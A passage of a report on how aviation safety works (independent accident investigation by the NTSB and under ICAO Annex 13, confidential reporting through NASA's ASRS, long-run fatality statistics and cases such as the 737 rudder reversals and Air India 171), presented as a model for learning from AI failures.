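# Aviation accident investigation and incident reporting as a model for learning from AI failures

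## What the aviation safety system consists of, and how safe flying has become

Several organisations share the work of keeping commercial aviation safe. Airlines fly the aircraft, and a regulator writes the rules and penalises those who break them. A separate public body investigates crashes. In some countries, including the United States, another office collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots, controllers and mechanics. Since the late 1960s, a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight has fallen about 39-fold worldwide, though better aircraft and training also explain some of the fall.

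Aviation's safety record matters to the debate over advanced AI because people cite it as a counterexample to the claim that societies fail to fix dangers they already know about. Our World in Data's *US airlines have transported passengers for more than two light-years* describes the long run of American airline flights without a crash and draws the hopeful conclusion that people can make a technology very safe if they want to.

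### The four parties

The operator is the airline. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and airlines, and can impose civil penalties. The FAA also runs air traffic control, and because failures there can cause a crash, there is good reason to keep the investigator outside the FAA.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the American safety investigation authority, a type of public body that finds the causes of accidents and neither regulates nor punishes. The NTSB describes its task as determining probable causes and issuing safety recommendations, which the recipient is usually free to reject. It does rule on punishments when people appeal against the FAA's certificate actions and civil penalties, but it does not start them.

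Confidential reports go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), run by NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake, and in return the FAA offers limited immunity, meaning it promises not to penalize an unintentional violation if the reporter meets certain conditions.

Most countries have some version of the first three. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets the common standards. Annex 13 to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, contains the international standards for accident investigation.

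### Accidents, incidents and near misses

An accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft that causes death, serious injury or major damage. In March 2026 an Air Canada jet and a fire truck collided on a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both pilots died. PBS reported that a firefighter in the truck had heard a controller call "stop, stop" but did not know whom the controller meant.

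An incident is less serious than an accident but affects safety, or could. In early 2024, the rudder pedals of a United Airlines Boeing 737 MAX stuck shortly after it landed at Newark. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB investigated. That September, as AeroXplorer noted, the board urgently warned that a defective component in certain 737s could make the rudder controls fail.

A near miss is an incident that could have become an accident but caused little or no harm. One took place in 2013 near Reagan National Airport in Washington. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) described it as eerily similar to the January 2025 collision near the same airport between an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet, which killed 67 people. A few metres can separate a near miss from an accident, so safety specialists treat near misses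 as evidence about future accidents.

### One failure, from crash to rule

In the NPR interview *Pilot and journalist says fault lines beginning to show*, James Fallows, a journalist and private pilot, said the creed of American aviation is that "no passenger should die for the same reason twice". Following it requires a repeating cycle of detecting problems, analyzing them, recommending changes, making those changes and checking the results. All five steps followed the crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407.

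Detection came in the worst form. On 12 February 2009 the aircraft, a turboprop on approach to Buffalo, New York, stalled and fell onto a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. Reports from crews and controllers can reveal a hazard sooner, provided somebody acts on them. (The FAA held reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft before the Washington collision, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).)

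The NTSB then found that the aircraft had stalled because the captain pulled back on the control column when a warning device shook it. Pulling back raises the nose and deepens a stall. Investigators in this tradition also ask what made such an error likely, so the Colgan inquiry went beyond blaming the captain, who had died, and examined the airline's training and its procedures for managing airspeed. In a statement on the Washington collision, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) described human error as "a consequence, not a cause", and as a symptom of deeper failures in the system.

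The analysis led to 25 nonbinding recommendations to the FAA. In 2010 Congress passed an aviation safety act, and in 2013 the FAA implemented its best-known provision, which requires airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. This rule is the most famous consequence of the crash, but the NTSB had never asked for a 1,500-hour minimum. Congress wrote the requirement itself, in response to concerns that the investigation had made public.

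The NTSB checks responses to its recommendations by grading them. *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the board judged 11 of 33 FAA responses on the Washington collision unacceptable. The accident record is a second check. After Colgan, no American passenger airline had another major crash for almost 16 years. That is consistent with the changes having worked, but it cannot show which of them did, and such crashes were already rare in the United States before 2009.

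### Half a century of falling risk

The standard source for the long-term record is a series by Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, which he and Jan Reig Torra last extended in "Airline safety: Still getting better?" They count passenger deaths per boarding. Barnett prefers this to deaths per mile or accidents per flight hour because travellers would want to know their odds of dying when they board a flight. The count is worldwide and includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents, but not deaths from Covid-19 caught on board, which the two estimated separately. The figures below come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, and the last column is calculated from them.

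| Period | One death per | Gain on the period before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7-fold |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1-fold |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9-fold |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7-fold |

The risk has halved roughly every nine years, which is a drop of some 7% a year, also Barnett's figure. Dividing 13.7 million by 350,000 gives a 39-fold fall overall, equivalent to about 5.3 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 39). Those halvings took place over the 47.5 years between the midpoint of the first period, the start of 1973, and that of the last, the middle of 2020.

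The 1.7-fold gain in the last row is close to the usual pace. It looks like a slowdown because the final period is only five years long, so its midpoint comes about seven and a half years after the previous one. The decade 2008–2017 stands out because the risk fell almost threefold.

Risk also varies widely between countries, which a world average doesn't show. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by safety record. The top tier consists of the United States, most of Europe, China, Japan and a few others, and the second includes India, Brazil, Turkey and South Korea. Across these two tiers, the risk in 2018–2022 was about one death per 80 million boardings. In the third tier, which is every other country, the risk was 36.5 times that of the top tier. Risk in the third tier also fell by about half, so those countries are improving at about the same rate but from a far worse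 starting point. Barnett observed that in theory they could catch up faster, since other countries have already learned the lessons.

In the safest countries, passenger deaths have become so rare that a single crash can account for most of them. The top two tiers together had 153 passenger deaths in those five years, and 123 of them came from one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, their death rate would have been about a fifth as high.

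### The figures for 2025

ICAO and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for more than 370 airlines, both publish annual counts of accidents and deaths. Their figures for 2025 differ on nearly everything, but both show that accidents fell and deaths rose.

| | IATA 2024 | IATA 2025 | ICAO 2024 | ICAO 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents | 54 | 51 | 95 | 85 |
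| Accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 7 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Deaths | 244 | 394 | 296 | 387 |

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap in accidents. IATA counts a non-fatal event only if the aircraft is a total loss or has structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10% of its hull reserve value, whichever is lower. Annex 13 also counts serious injuries, so a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence is an accident under Annex 13 but not in IATA's count. If ICAO's statisticians apply the Annex 13 definition, that would help explain why they report 34 more accidents even though they cover only scheduled services, while IATA also includes charter and repositioning flights. IATA has not changed its dollar threshold since 2005, so inflation has brought milder accidents into its count, and the long-run improvement is somewhat greater than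 its figures show.

ICAO's and IATA's figures for fatal accidents moved in opposite directions. ICAO reported a 60% fall in the fatal accident rate, while IATA reported one more fatal accident than the year before and two more than its five-year average. The totals are so low that the trend can reverse depending on whether a definition includes a few crashes, so neither organization's figure for a single year is a reliable guide.

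Deaths rose because they depend on how many people are aboard the few aircraft that crash and how many of them survive. Air India 171 and the jet in the Washington collision accounted for 305 of IATA's 394 deaths, or 77%. (ICAO attributes 260 deaths to a single accident, while IATA counts 241 for Air India 171 because it includes only people on board.) The fatal accidents of 2025 were also much harder to survive, whatever the size of the aircraft. IATA calculates a "fatality risk" that adds up the share of people aboard who died in each accident, so a crash without survivors counts as one whether it kills 12 people or 240. That measure rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Multiplied by the number of flights, this is equivalent to about two crashes without survivors in 2024 and between six and seven in 2025.

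ICAO reports 78 deaths per billion passengers in 2025, up from 65 in 2024. That is one death per 12.8 million passengers, compared with one per 15.4 million the year before. ICAO's measure is only loosely comparable to Barnett's, but both years are close to his figure of one per 13.7 million for 2018–2022, with no sign yet of the next halving. One or two years prove little either way. IATA's five-year averages are steadier, and they improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. At that pace, the accident rate would halve in about 13 years.

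### Is American flying getting less safe?

The NTSB and Fallows disagreed on this question in November 2026. On 12 November *The New York Times Magazine* published his article "Is Air Travel Getting Less Safe?" He accepted that by every statistical measure American air travel "remains phenomenally safe", but argued that the foundations of that record may be weakening. *Pay Attention to What Happened in Newark* (Fallows, 2025) had made the same distinction, saying that there was no need to worry about tomorrow's flight but good reason to worry that the golden age of safe flying is ending. As evidence in 2026, he cited a run of events that included the LaGuardia collision and a cargo jet's overrun at Miami in September. He also cited the Trump administration's dismissal of hundreds of FAA employees and its gutting of federal advisory panels.

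The NTSB publicly rebuked the article the same day, which *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* (Daleo, 2026) called atypical. The board said that flying "remains incredibly safe" and that Fallows had distorted what it told him. It objected that he had listed the 1,500-hour rule as a result of NTSB recommendations. It also objected that he had implied the Army pilots in the Washington collision were negligent, when investigators had found that the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft prevented an effective warning. Finally, it accused the article of trying to malign the President.

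The two sides hardly differ on the statistics, and the figures Daleo collected show no clear deterioration. Accidents across American civil aviation fell from 6.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2010 to 4.5 in 2024, but most of those involve small private aircraft, so the rate is a poor measure of airline safety. Runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, fell from 30 per million take-offs and landings in 2025 to 26 in 2026 up to mid-November. There were 22 of the most serious kind in 2023, 7 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 10 so far in 2026. IATA's regional figures are less reassuring. The accident rate of North American carriers rose from 1.49 to 1.68 per million flights in 2025, above a five-year average of 1.33, though ground damage and tail strikes were the most common types.

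None of this can settle whether Fallows's forecast is right. One major airline crash in nearly 16 years is too few to reveal a trend, and he was forecasting a loss of staff and expertise that might take years to show up in the accident rate. The NTSB was more accurate on the disputed facts, but it did not rebut the forecast, and Homendy herself had told the magazine that "we are seeing the vulnerabilities in real time".

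The day after the article appeared, a router outage cut communications at air traffic control centres and stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. It affected more than 18,000 flights, according to Oladipo and Shepardson's *'I'm going to drive'* (2026). Industry experts in The Points Guy's *Is air travel ready for Thanksgiving?* saw a reliability problem more than a safety one, while the head of the FAA conceded that the system was old and fragile. On 18 November the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of the Washington collision, which Congress had commissioned. The committee found that some of the weaknesses identified after the crash remained, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026).

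## How an independent accident investigation works

The United States government began investigating air crashes in 1926, but it did not have an investigating body independent of the regulator until 1974. Before then, investigators often worked for the people whose rules and equipment they had to examine, or for a closely related office.

### Separating the investigator from the regulator

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* traces the board's origins to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding the causes of crashes. The department also licensed pilots, inspected aircraft and ran the radio beacons airliners navigated by, so an investigator who found a faulty beacon was criticising his own employer. In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri in poor weather, killing Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The department found fault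 mainly with the airline and the weather forecast. A Senate committee held its own hearings and blamed the department's navigation aids.

Congress created a separate Air Safety Board in 1938 to investigate accidents, but it lasted only two years. In 1940 its work passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also controlled airline routes and fares and wrote the safety rules. The FAA's predecessor agency took over writing the rules in 1958, while the Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents.

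The NTSB dates from 1967, when Congress gathered the federal transport agencies, including the FAA, into a new Department of Transportation. Congress wanted one investigator for aircraft, trains, ships, roads and pipelines, and placed it inside the department as a nominally independent agency. This became awkward once the board began examining the FAA, which belonged to the same department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 moved the NTSB out of the department because Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent from any other" federal agency.

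The board can compel people to give evidence, but, as the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) notes, it cannot regulate them. This is often a weakness, but it also protects the board's judgement. If the NTSB wrote the rules for pilot training, it would have to judge its own rules after a crash that involved poor training.

### From the first call to the published report

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 as the Boeing 737-9 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived, and eight people had minor injuries. The investigation went through all the usual stages.

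An investigation begins with notification. An American operator must immediately tell the NTSB about any accident and about certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire. The board keeps investigators on call around the clock and sends one of its members to major crashes to brief the public.

The operator must preserve the wreckage and the aircraft's records until investigators take custody of the wreckage. People may move the wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or save it from damage. After the Alaska accident, the door plug, which was the most important piece, was missing until a Portland schoolteacher found it in his back garden. Its condition helped investigators establish that four bolts meant to hold it in place had been absent during the flight.

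Investigators next examine the recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading, and the cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds. Flight 1282's voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and it recorded over the accident because nobody cut its power in time. In 2025 the board's laboratories read out 529 recorders and other electronic devices from all forms of transport.

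Investigators can enter property, inspect records, test parts and issue subpoenas. Their inquiry normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that a crime probably caused the crash. Even with these powers, investigators depend on companies keeping records. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug without creating the required removal record, which made it much harder to establish who had done the work and why nobody had put the bolts back.

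The NTSB does not have its own experts on every aircraft component, so it invites companies and organisations involved in the accident to contribute specialists, under what it calls the party system. The FAA participates by right, and the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union usually join. Their specialists work in groups on subjects such as structures, engines and flight controls, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. Everyone in a group sees the facts as they emerge, and each party may submit its own proposed findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis without the parties.

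Parties to an NTSB investigation must not disclose evidence before the board does. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines inquiry after a Boeing executive gave reporters unreleased details. She had also described the inquiry as a search for the person responsible for the work on the door plug. The board objected that it was looking for the probable cause, not for an individual to blame.

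In a complicated case, the board may hold a public hearing before it completes its analysis. Its hearing on the January 2025 Washington collision lasted 33 hours over three days. The board can also issue urgent recommendations at any stage. It did so 37 days after the Washington collision, once it had established that the helicopter route passed too close to the path of landing aircraft.

Finally, in major cases, the members vote in public on the findings, the recommendations and the probable cause, which is the board's judgement of what most likely led to the accident. In the Alaska case, they cited Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also named the FAA's ineffective inspections as a contributing factor. An investigator inside the FAA would have found that harder to write. The full process took almost 18 months. Few cases go this far.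 In 2025, the members adopted 18 reports, and staff issued the other 1,418 under delegated authority.

### Other countries' rights, and the limits on lawsuits

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, though it may delegate the work. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and where its operator is based, can each appoint an accredited representative, who may bring technical advisers, visit the site, examine the wreckage and see the relevant evidence. A country whose citizens died has narrower rights, including the right to send an expert.

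When a helicopter crashed in Uttarakhand, killing all six people aboard, France joined the Indian inquiry because the helicopter was an Airbus design. Republic World's *Uttarakhand Helicopter Crash* reports that France's investigation bureau appointed an accredited representative, with advisers from Airbus Helicopters and the engine maker Safran. The United States builds so many aircraft that the NTSB expects to support more than 450 new foreign investigations a year.

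The lead country should send the others a preliminary report within 30 days. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident. Before publication, it sends a draft to the participating countries, which normally have 60 days to comment. If the investigators reject a country's comments, that country can ask them to attach the comments to the report.

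These rights don't guarantee agreement. When Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash near Addis Ababa, the NTSB complained that the report left out its full comments, and published them itself. The NTSB accepted that Boeing's flight control software had pushed the nose down, but thought the report had neglected the crew's performance. The criticism may have been technically fair, but it also helped an American manufacturer. Annex 13 has no court to decide between the two investigators.

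In the United States, no part of an NTSB board report may serve as evidence in a civil suit for damages over an accident discussed in that report. The ban covers the board's analysis and its probable cause. Lawyers can still use the separate factual reports that investigators publish, and investigators may testify about what they observed but not give expert opinions. Federal law also restricts access to cockpit voice recordings, though the board publishes transcripts. The rules make it easier for an airline or manufacturer to cooperate without also writing its opponent's case. They don't remove the incentive to argue over the findings, since claimants can read the report and hire experts to reach the same conclusion from the published facts. (Criminal prosecution raises separate questions, which depend heavily on the country.)

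### The Boeing 737 rudder, 1991–2001

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737-200, was about to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically. All 25 people aboard died. Investigators suspected the rudder, among other possible causes. The rudder is the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right when a pilot presses a pedal. But the data recorder had tracked only altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the pilots' use of the radio, not the rudder's position. In December 1992, after 21 months, the board reported that it could not determine the cause. It said the most likely explanations were a fault in the flight controls and a violent gust from the nearby mountains.

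A clue had appeared in July 1992, when a United captain checking the controls of another 737 on the ground in Chicago felt the rudder pedals jam. Tests showed that the hydraulic valve for that aircraft's rudder could, under some conditions, move the rudder the wrong way. The FAA later ordered tests and modifications to these valves, but nobody could show that the fault had caused the Colorado crash.

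On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a 737-300, flew into the wake of a Boeing 727 as it approached Pittsburgh. It rolled left and dived into the ground in less than half a minute, killing all 132 people aboard. Its flight recorder tracked roughly twice as many measurements as the one on Flight 585, but neither recorded the position of the rudder or pedals. Investigators instead calculated which rudder movements could have produced the recorded changes in heading. A rudder swung fully to the left fitted the data. They also flew a 737 through the wake of a 727 and found that the wake alone should not have caused a crash.

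This meant that either the crew had pressed the left pedal and held it down or the rudder had moved against their commands. Boeing argued that the evidence didn't establish a mechanical fault and suggested that the crew was responsible. The airline and the pilots' union blamed the rudder. The voice recorder had captured the first officer grunting, which the board eventually took as a sign that he was pushing hard against a pedal that would not move.

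On 9 June 1996 the crew of Eastwind Airlines Flight 517 survived what looked like the same failure. Their 737-200 was descending towards Richmond, Virginia, with 53 people aboard when it suddenly yawed and rolled to the right. The captain pressed the left rudder pedal, which felt stiff and did not correct the turn. He used the ailerons, the panels on the wings that control roll, and added power on the right engine. The crew switched off the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. The aircraft recovered and landed safely.

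The Eastwind plane's higher speed helps to explain why the people aboard survived. The faster a 737 flies, the better its ailerons can counteract the rudder. Below a certain "crossover" airspeed, even full aileron cannot stop the roll that a fully deflected rudder causes. Flight 427 had been flying at about 190 knots with its flaps slightly extended, close to its crossover speed, while the Eastwind plane was flying at about 250 knots. Investigators could now ask the surviving pilots how the pedals had felt and test parts from an undamaged aircraft.

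The valve contained two metal slides, one inside the other. Normally, pressing a pedal moved the slides so that hydraulic fluid pushed the rudder in the matching direction. If one slide jammed, the other was supposed to keep the rudder under control. In October 1996 engineers cooled the rudder control unit from Flight 427 and pumped hot fluid through it, and the outer slide jammed. Boeing's engineers studied the test data and found that, with the outer slide jammed, the inner slide could travel too far and connect the wrong fluid passages. Pressing the right pedal would then move the rudder left, and a pilot who pressed harder to correct it would keep it there.

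In March 1999, four and a half years after the Pittsburgh crash, the board concluded that this kind of reversal had most likely caused it. In March 2001, ten years after the Colorado Springs crash, the board revised its report on Flight 585 and reached the same conclusion. The FAA later required a redesigned rudder control system.

Investigators learned from Flight 585 that there was an unexplained problem, obtained the data and the valve for the decisive tests from Flight 427, and had living witnesses from Eastwind. The board still had to infer the cause. The valve from Flight 427 had no marks of a jam, but the tests had shown that a jam need not leave any. The board was right to keep the first case open to revision, but while the cause was unknown, 132 people died and airlines flew thousands of 737s with the suspect design.

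### Depending on the companies under investigation

The rudder inquiry was also a test of the party system. The NTSB needed Boeing's data, equipment and engineers to investigate a fault for which Boeing might have to pay. Boeing's engineers identified the reversal, but the company disputed that it had caused the crash. The process seems to have stayed honest because the parties wanted different answers. The pilots' union had a strong motive to challenge the theory that the crew had pressed the wrong pedal, while Boeing stood to gain from casting doubt on the rudder reversal.

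That protection weakens if all the parties prefer the same answer, or if only one of them understands the equipment. At the end of the 1990s, RAND researchers hired by the NTSB to review its methods warned of conflicts of interest in the party system and urged the board to use more outside expertise. An AI investigation board would probably face a harder version of this problem, since a developer may be the only organisation that knows its own model in detail.

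The NTSB's ability to check what the parties tell it depends partly on how many staff it has. That number fell from a high of 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025, after retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, and the agency expected to lose more staff in 2026.

### Who controls the board

The board is separate from the Department of Transportation but has never been independent of the White House. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation representing one dismissed member, quotes the 1974 Act as allowing a president to remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

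President Trump dismissed that member, the vice chair Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Brown, a Democrat, had more than a year and a half of his term left. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025), senators objected that the president had given no justification. WTOP News' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026) reported that experts could not remember a similar dismissal from the NTSB. Brown sued, and later added a claim of racial discrimination. The White House has said that he was dismissed because of his performance. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration had asked the judge to dismiss his case, arguing that the legal protection is unconstitutional. If the courts accept that argument, a president could remove a member for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

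The White House also fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the lead board member at the scene of the Washington collision, on 6 March 2026. After Inman said he had been given no reason, the White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the board's meetings. He denied it all and called his removal "a political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026). At the time, Congress was debating whether to require aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had long recommended the requirement, but Inman had recently questioned whether the technology was ready, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*. No public evidence shows that he was fired over this issue.

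Inman's removal left two members from each party and gave Trump the chance to appoint a third Republican. In August, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the retirement of the new vice chairman, Michael Graham, would reduce the board to three unless another member joined before 2 October. Three members make a quorum, so one more departure would then prevent the board from voting on reports.

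No public evidence shows that either dismissal changed a finding. The board still criticised the FAA's air traffic control organisation over the Washington collision and later rejected many of the agency's responses. But members who can lose their jobs without good cause might quietly soften a finding, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. In November 2026 the board complained that Fallows had tried to malign the President, which was a strange concern for an accident investigator but does not prove pressure.

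### Air India 171

India's inquiry into the crash of Air India Flight 171 has had more trouble with independence and deadlines. The London-bound Boeing 787 crashed just after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau is leading the inquiry, and the United States has full rights to participate as the country that designed and built the aircraft.

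The bureau released its preliminary report on 12 July 2025, 30 days after the crash. The fuel switches for both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off, and the engines lost power. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so. The investigators did not identify the speakers or establish why the switches had moved. Publishing only this much met the deadline, but it also invited the public to decide which pilot was to blame. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the captain's father, Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, has accused officials of implying during a visit to his home that his son had cut off the fuel.

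Sabharwal and other petitioners have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry. The bureau and India's aviation regulator both come under the Ministry of Civil Aviation, an arrangement the US Congress abandoned in 1974. Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash* reports that the petitioners' lawyer alleged three of the five investigators had come from the regulator. If so, some of the investigators may have to judge the oversight of their former or current colleagues, even if no one improperly influences them. The court has put the request on hold until it sees the final report.

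That report is late. According to Chitra's *Air India 171 Crash Final Report Unlikely By June 12*, British, American and European investigators had reportedly not received a draft by June 2026. On the first anniversary of the crash, the government said it would publish the report only after the investigation and international review were complete (*Ahmedabad Plane Crash*, IANS, 2026). In July it promised to give the Supreme Court a draft in a sealed envelope in early October. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) adds that the bureau claimed that the law absolutely bans giving the cockpit recordings to the public or any outside committee. Such a ban protects crews who speak freely in the cockpit, but it also prevents the captain's family from checking the evidence against him.

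On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was in its last stage and asked for another two or three weeks. That timetable would be tight even if the draft had already gone to the other countries. If the bureau sent it on the day of the hearing and they used their full 60 days, the bureau could not publish before mid-January 2027.

On 30 November, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked the bureau to examine a serious electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022. In a letter quoted in Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the federation said investigators should do this before drawing conclusions, but it did not claim that the failure had contributed to the crash. The bureau had not set a date for its final report at the start of December, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022*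 (2026).

A complicated crash can justify missing the 12-month target, as the rudder cases show. But the bureau has also been slow with smaller accidents. In October 2026, it published its final report on a Learjet crash at Mumbai that everyone aboard had survived just over three years earlier. According to Republic World's *Unstabilised Approach, Low-Altitude Stall Caused 2023 Mumbai Learjet Crash*, the investigators concluded that the crew had continued an unstable approach and stalled close to the ground, and they recommended a review of stall-recovery training. If the report had met the target, pilots elsewhere could have used that advice in 2024.

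### How many investigations produce a report

IATA examined investigations worldwide from 2019 to 2023 and found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports as the Chicago Convention requires. It stopped at 2023 because investigations routinely take more than a year. The table shows its regional results alongside average accident rates for a slightly later period.

| Region | Reports completed as required, 2019–2023 | Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 |
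| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 81% | 2.26 |
| North America | 78% | 1.33 |
| Europe | 75% | 1.11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 68% | 0.99 |
| North Asia | 67% | 0.18 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 67% | 1.01 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 60% | 2.02 |
| Africa | 19% | 9.37 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because countries investigate accidents on their own territory while IATA assigns accident rates to the region where the airline is registered. Some of the percentages must also be based on very few accidents, since airlines from North Asia average only about one a year and those from the Middle East and North Africa about two. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has the highest completion rate for reports but also the second-worst accident rate, so a high completion rate doesn't make a region safe. A completed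 report also doesn't show that its investigators were free to criticise the government.

Africa has the highest accident rate but the fewest completed reports. Since 2018, African cases have made up most of the accidents that IATA cannot assign to a precise category, often because it lacks information. Willie Walsh, IATA's director general, called for international help for countries that lack the capacity to investigate. He also complained that some countries keep finished reports secret and that others publish reports without clear recommendations.

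## How confidential incident reporting works

Confidential reporting gathers evidence from people who made a mistake or noticed a hazard and landed safely, so investigators don't have to wait for an accident. William Reynard, a lawyer who ran the American system, ASRS, from 1980 to 1996, explained in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* why investigators need incident reports as well as accident investigations. Accidents are rare, he wrote, so there are few to learn from. The pilots are often dead, and survivors may keep quiet because admitting an error could have enormous legal and financial consequences. Incidents are far more common, the crew is alive to explain them, and usually nobody has grounds to sue.

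### TWA 514 and the warning that came first

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was on its way to Washington National Airport when strong crosswinds there forced it to divert to Dulles. When the aircraft was about 44 nautical miles from Dulles, a controller cleared it to approach runway 12 and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that the aircraft could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only on the last part of the approach. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one stretch of the route, but decided it didn't apply because the aircraft was not on that stretch. The aircraft flew through cloud into Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet. All 92 people aboard died.

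According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew believed that a controller watching them on radar would not clear them to approach until they were past any high ground. The controller thought the flight was navigating for itself and so was responsible for avoiding the ground. The board blamed unclear air traffic control procedures for this misunderstanding, but also thought the chart should have alerted the captain.

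Six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They realised only when they went over the chart afterwards that they had descended to 1,800 feet some 25 nautical miles out. The NTSB did not name their airline, but *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, an account of ASRS from about 2002, identifies it as United. The crew reported the mistake through a programme United had started in January 1974, which let pilots report without giving their names. United had promised not to punish them for what it learned. The airline then asked several of its other pilots about the chart, found that they read it correctly, and decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, but it warned its own crews in a notice that a clearance to approach generally left them on their own.

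NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) draws the lesson that no system existed to pass United's knowledge to other airlines. That is true, but the NTSB recorded that United had spoken to FAA staff at the Dulles tower. United's representative came away believing that controllers would in future wait until a flight was about 30 nautical miles out before clearing it for this approach. The NTSB also recorded that TWA already knew the wording was dangerous. Both TWA and the US Air Force had told the FAA that pilots might take "cleared for the approach" as permission to descend without restriction. In December 1970, the FAA had cautioned its controllers about a similar confusion, in a notice it cancelled the following June. Yet FAA witnesses told the inquiry that they had been unaware of any potential misunderstanding.

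With a national reporting system, TWA's pilots could have learned about a specific hazard at Dulles, and that might well have prevented the crash of Flight 514. But the system would not have made the FAA act on warnings it already had, and the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act on them as a contributing factor.

### Why the FAA handed the reports to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept hazards to themselves because they feared punishment. The witnesses recommended a reporting system with immunity, and the FAA launched one in May 1975, before the board had finished its report. On the first reporting form, the FAA promised to take no disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. The promise did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

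Pilots didn't trust the FAA's own reporting programme because they had to send reports of their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA's promise not to use the information did little to reassure them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to punish anyone. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

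Charles Billings, a physician at NASA, helped found the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). He and his colleagues soon had some evidence that people were acting on the reports. In a paper published in September 1976, Billings, Lauber and colleagues counted 108 replies from the FAA and others to ASRS's alerts, with action under way on 70 of them.

The arrangement has lasted for 50 years, even though ASRS still depends on the FAA for its budget and many of the reports criticise the FAA's procedures. NASA controls the reports, so the FAA can't look up who sent them.

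### What happens to a report

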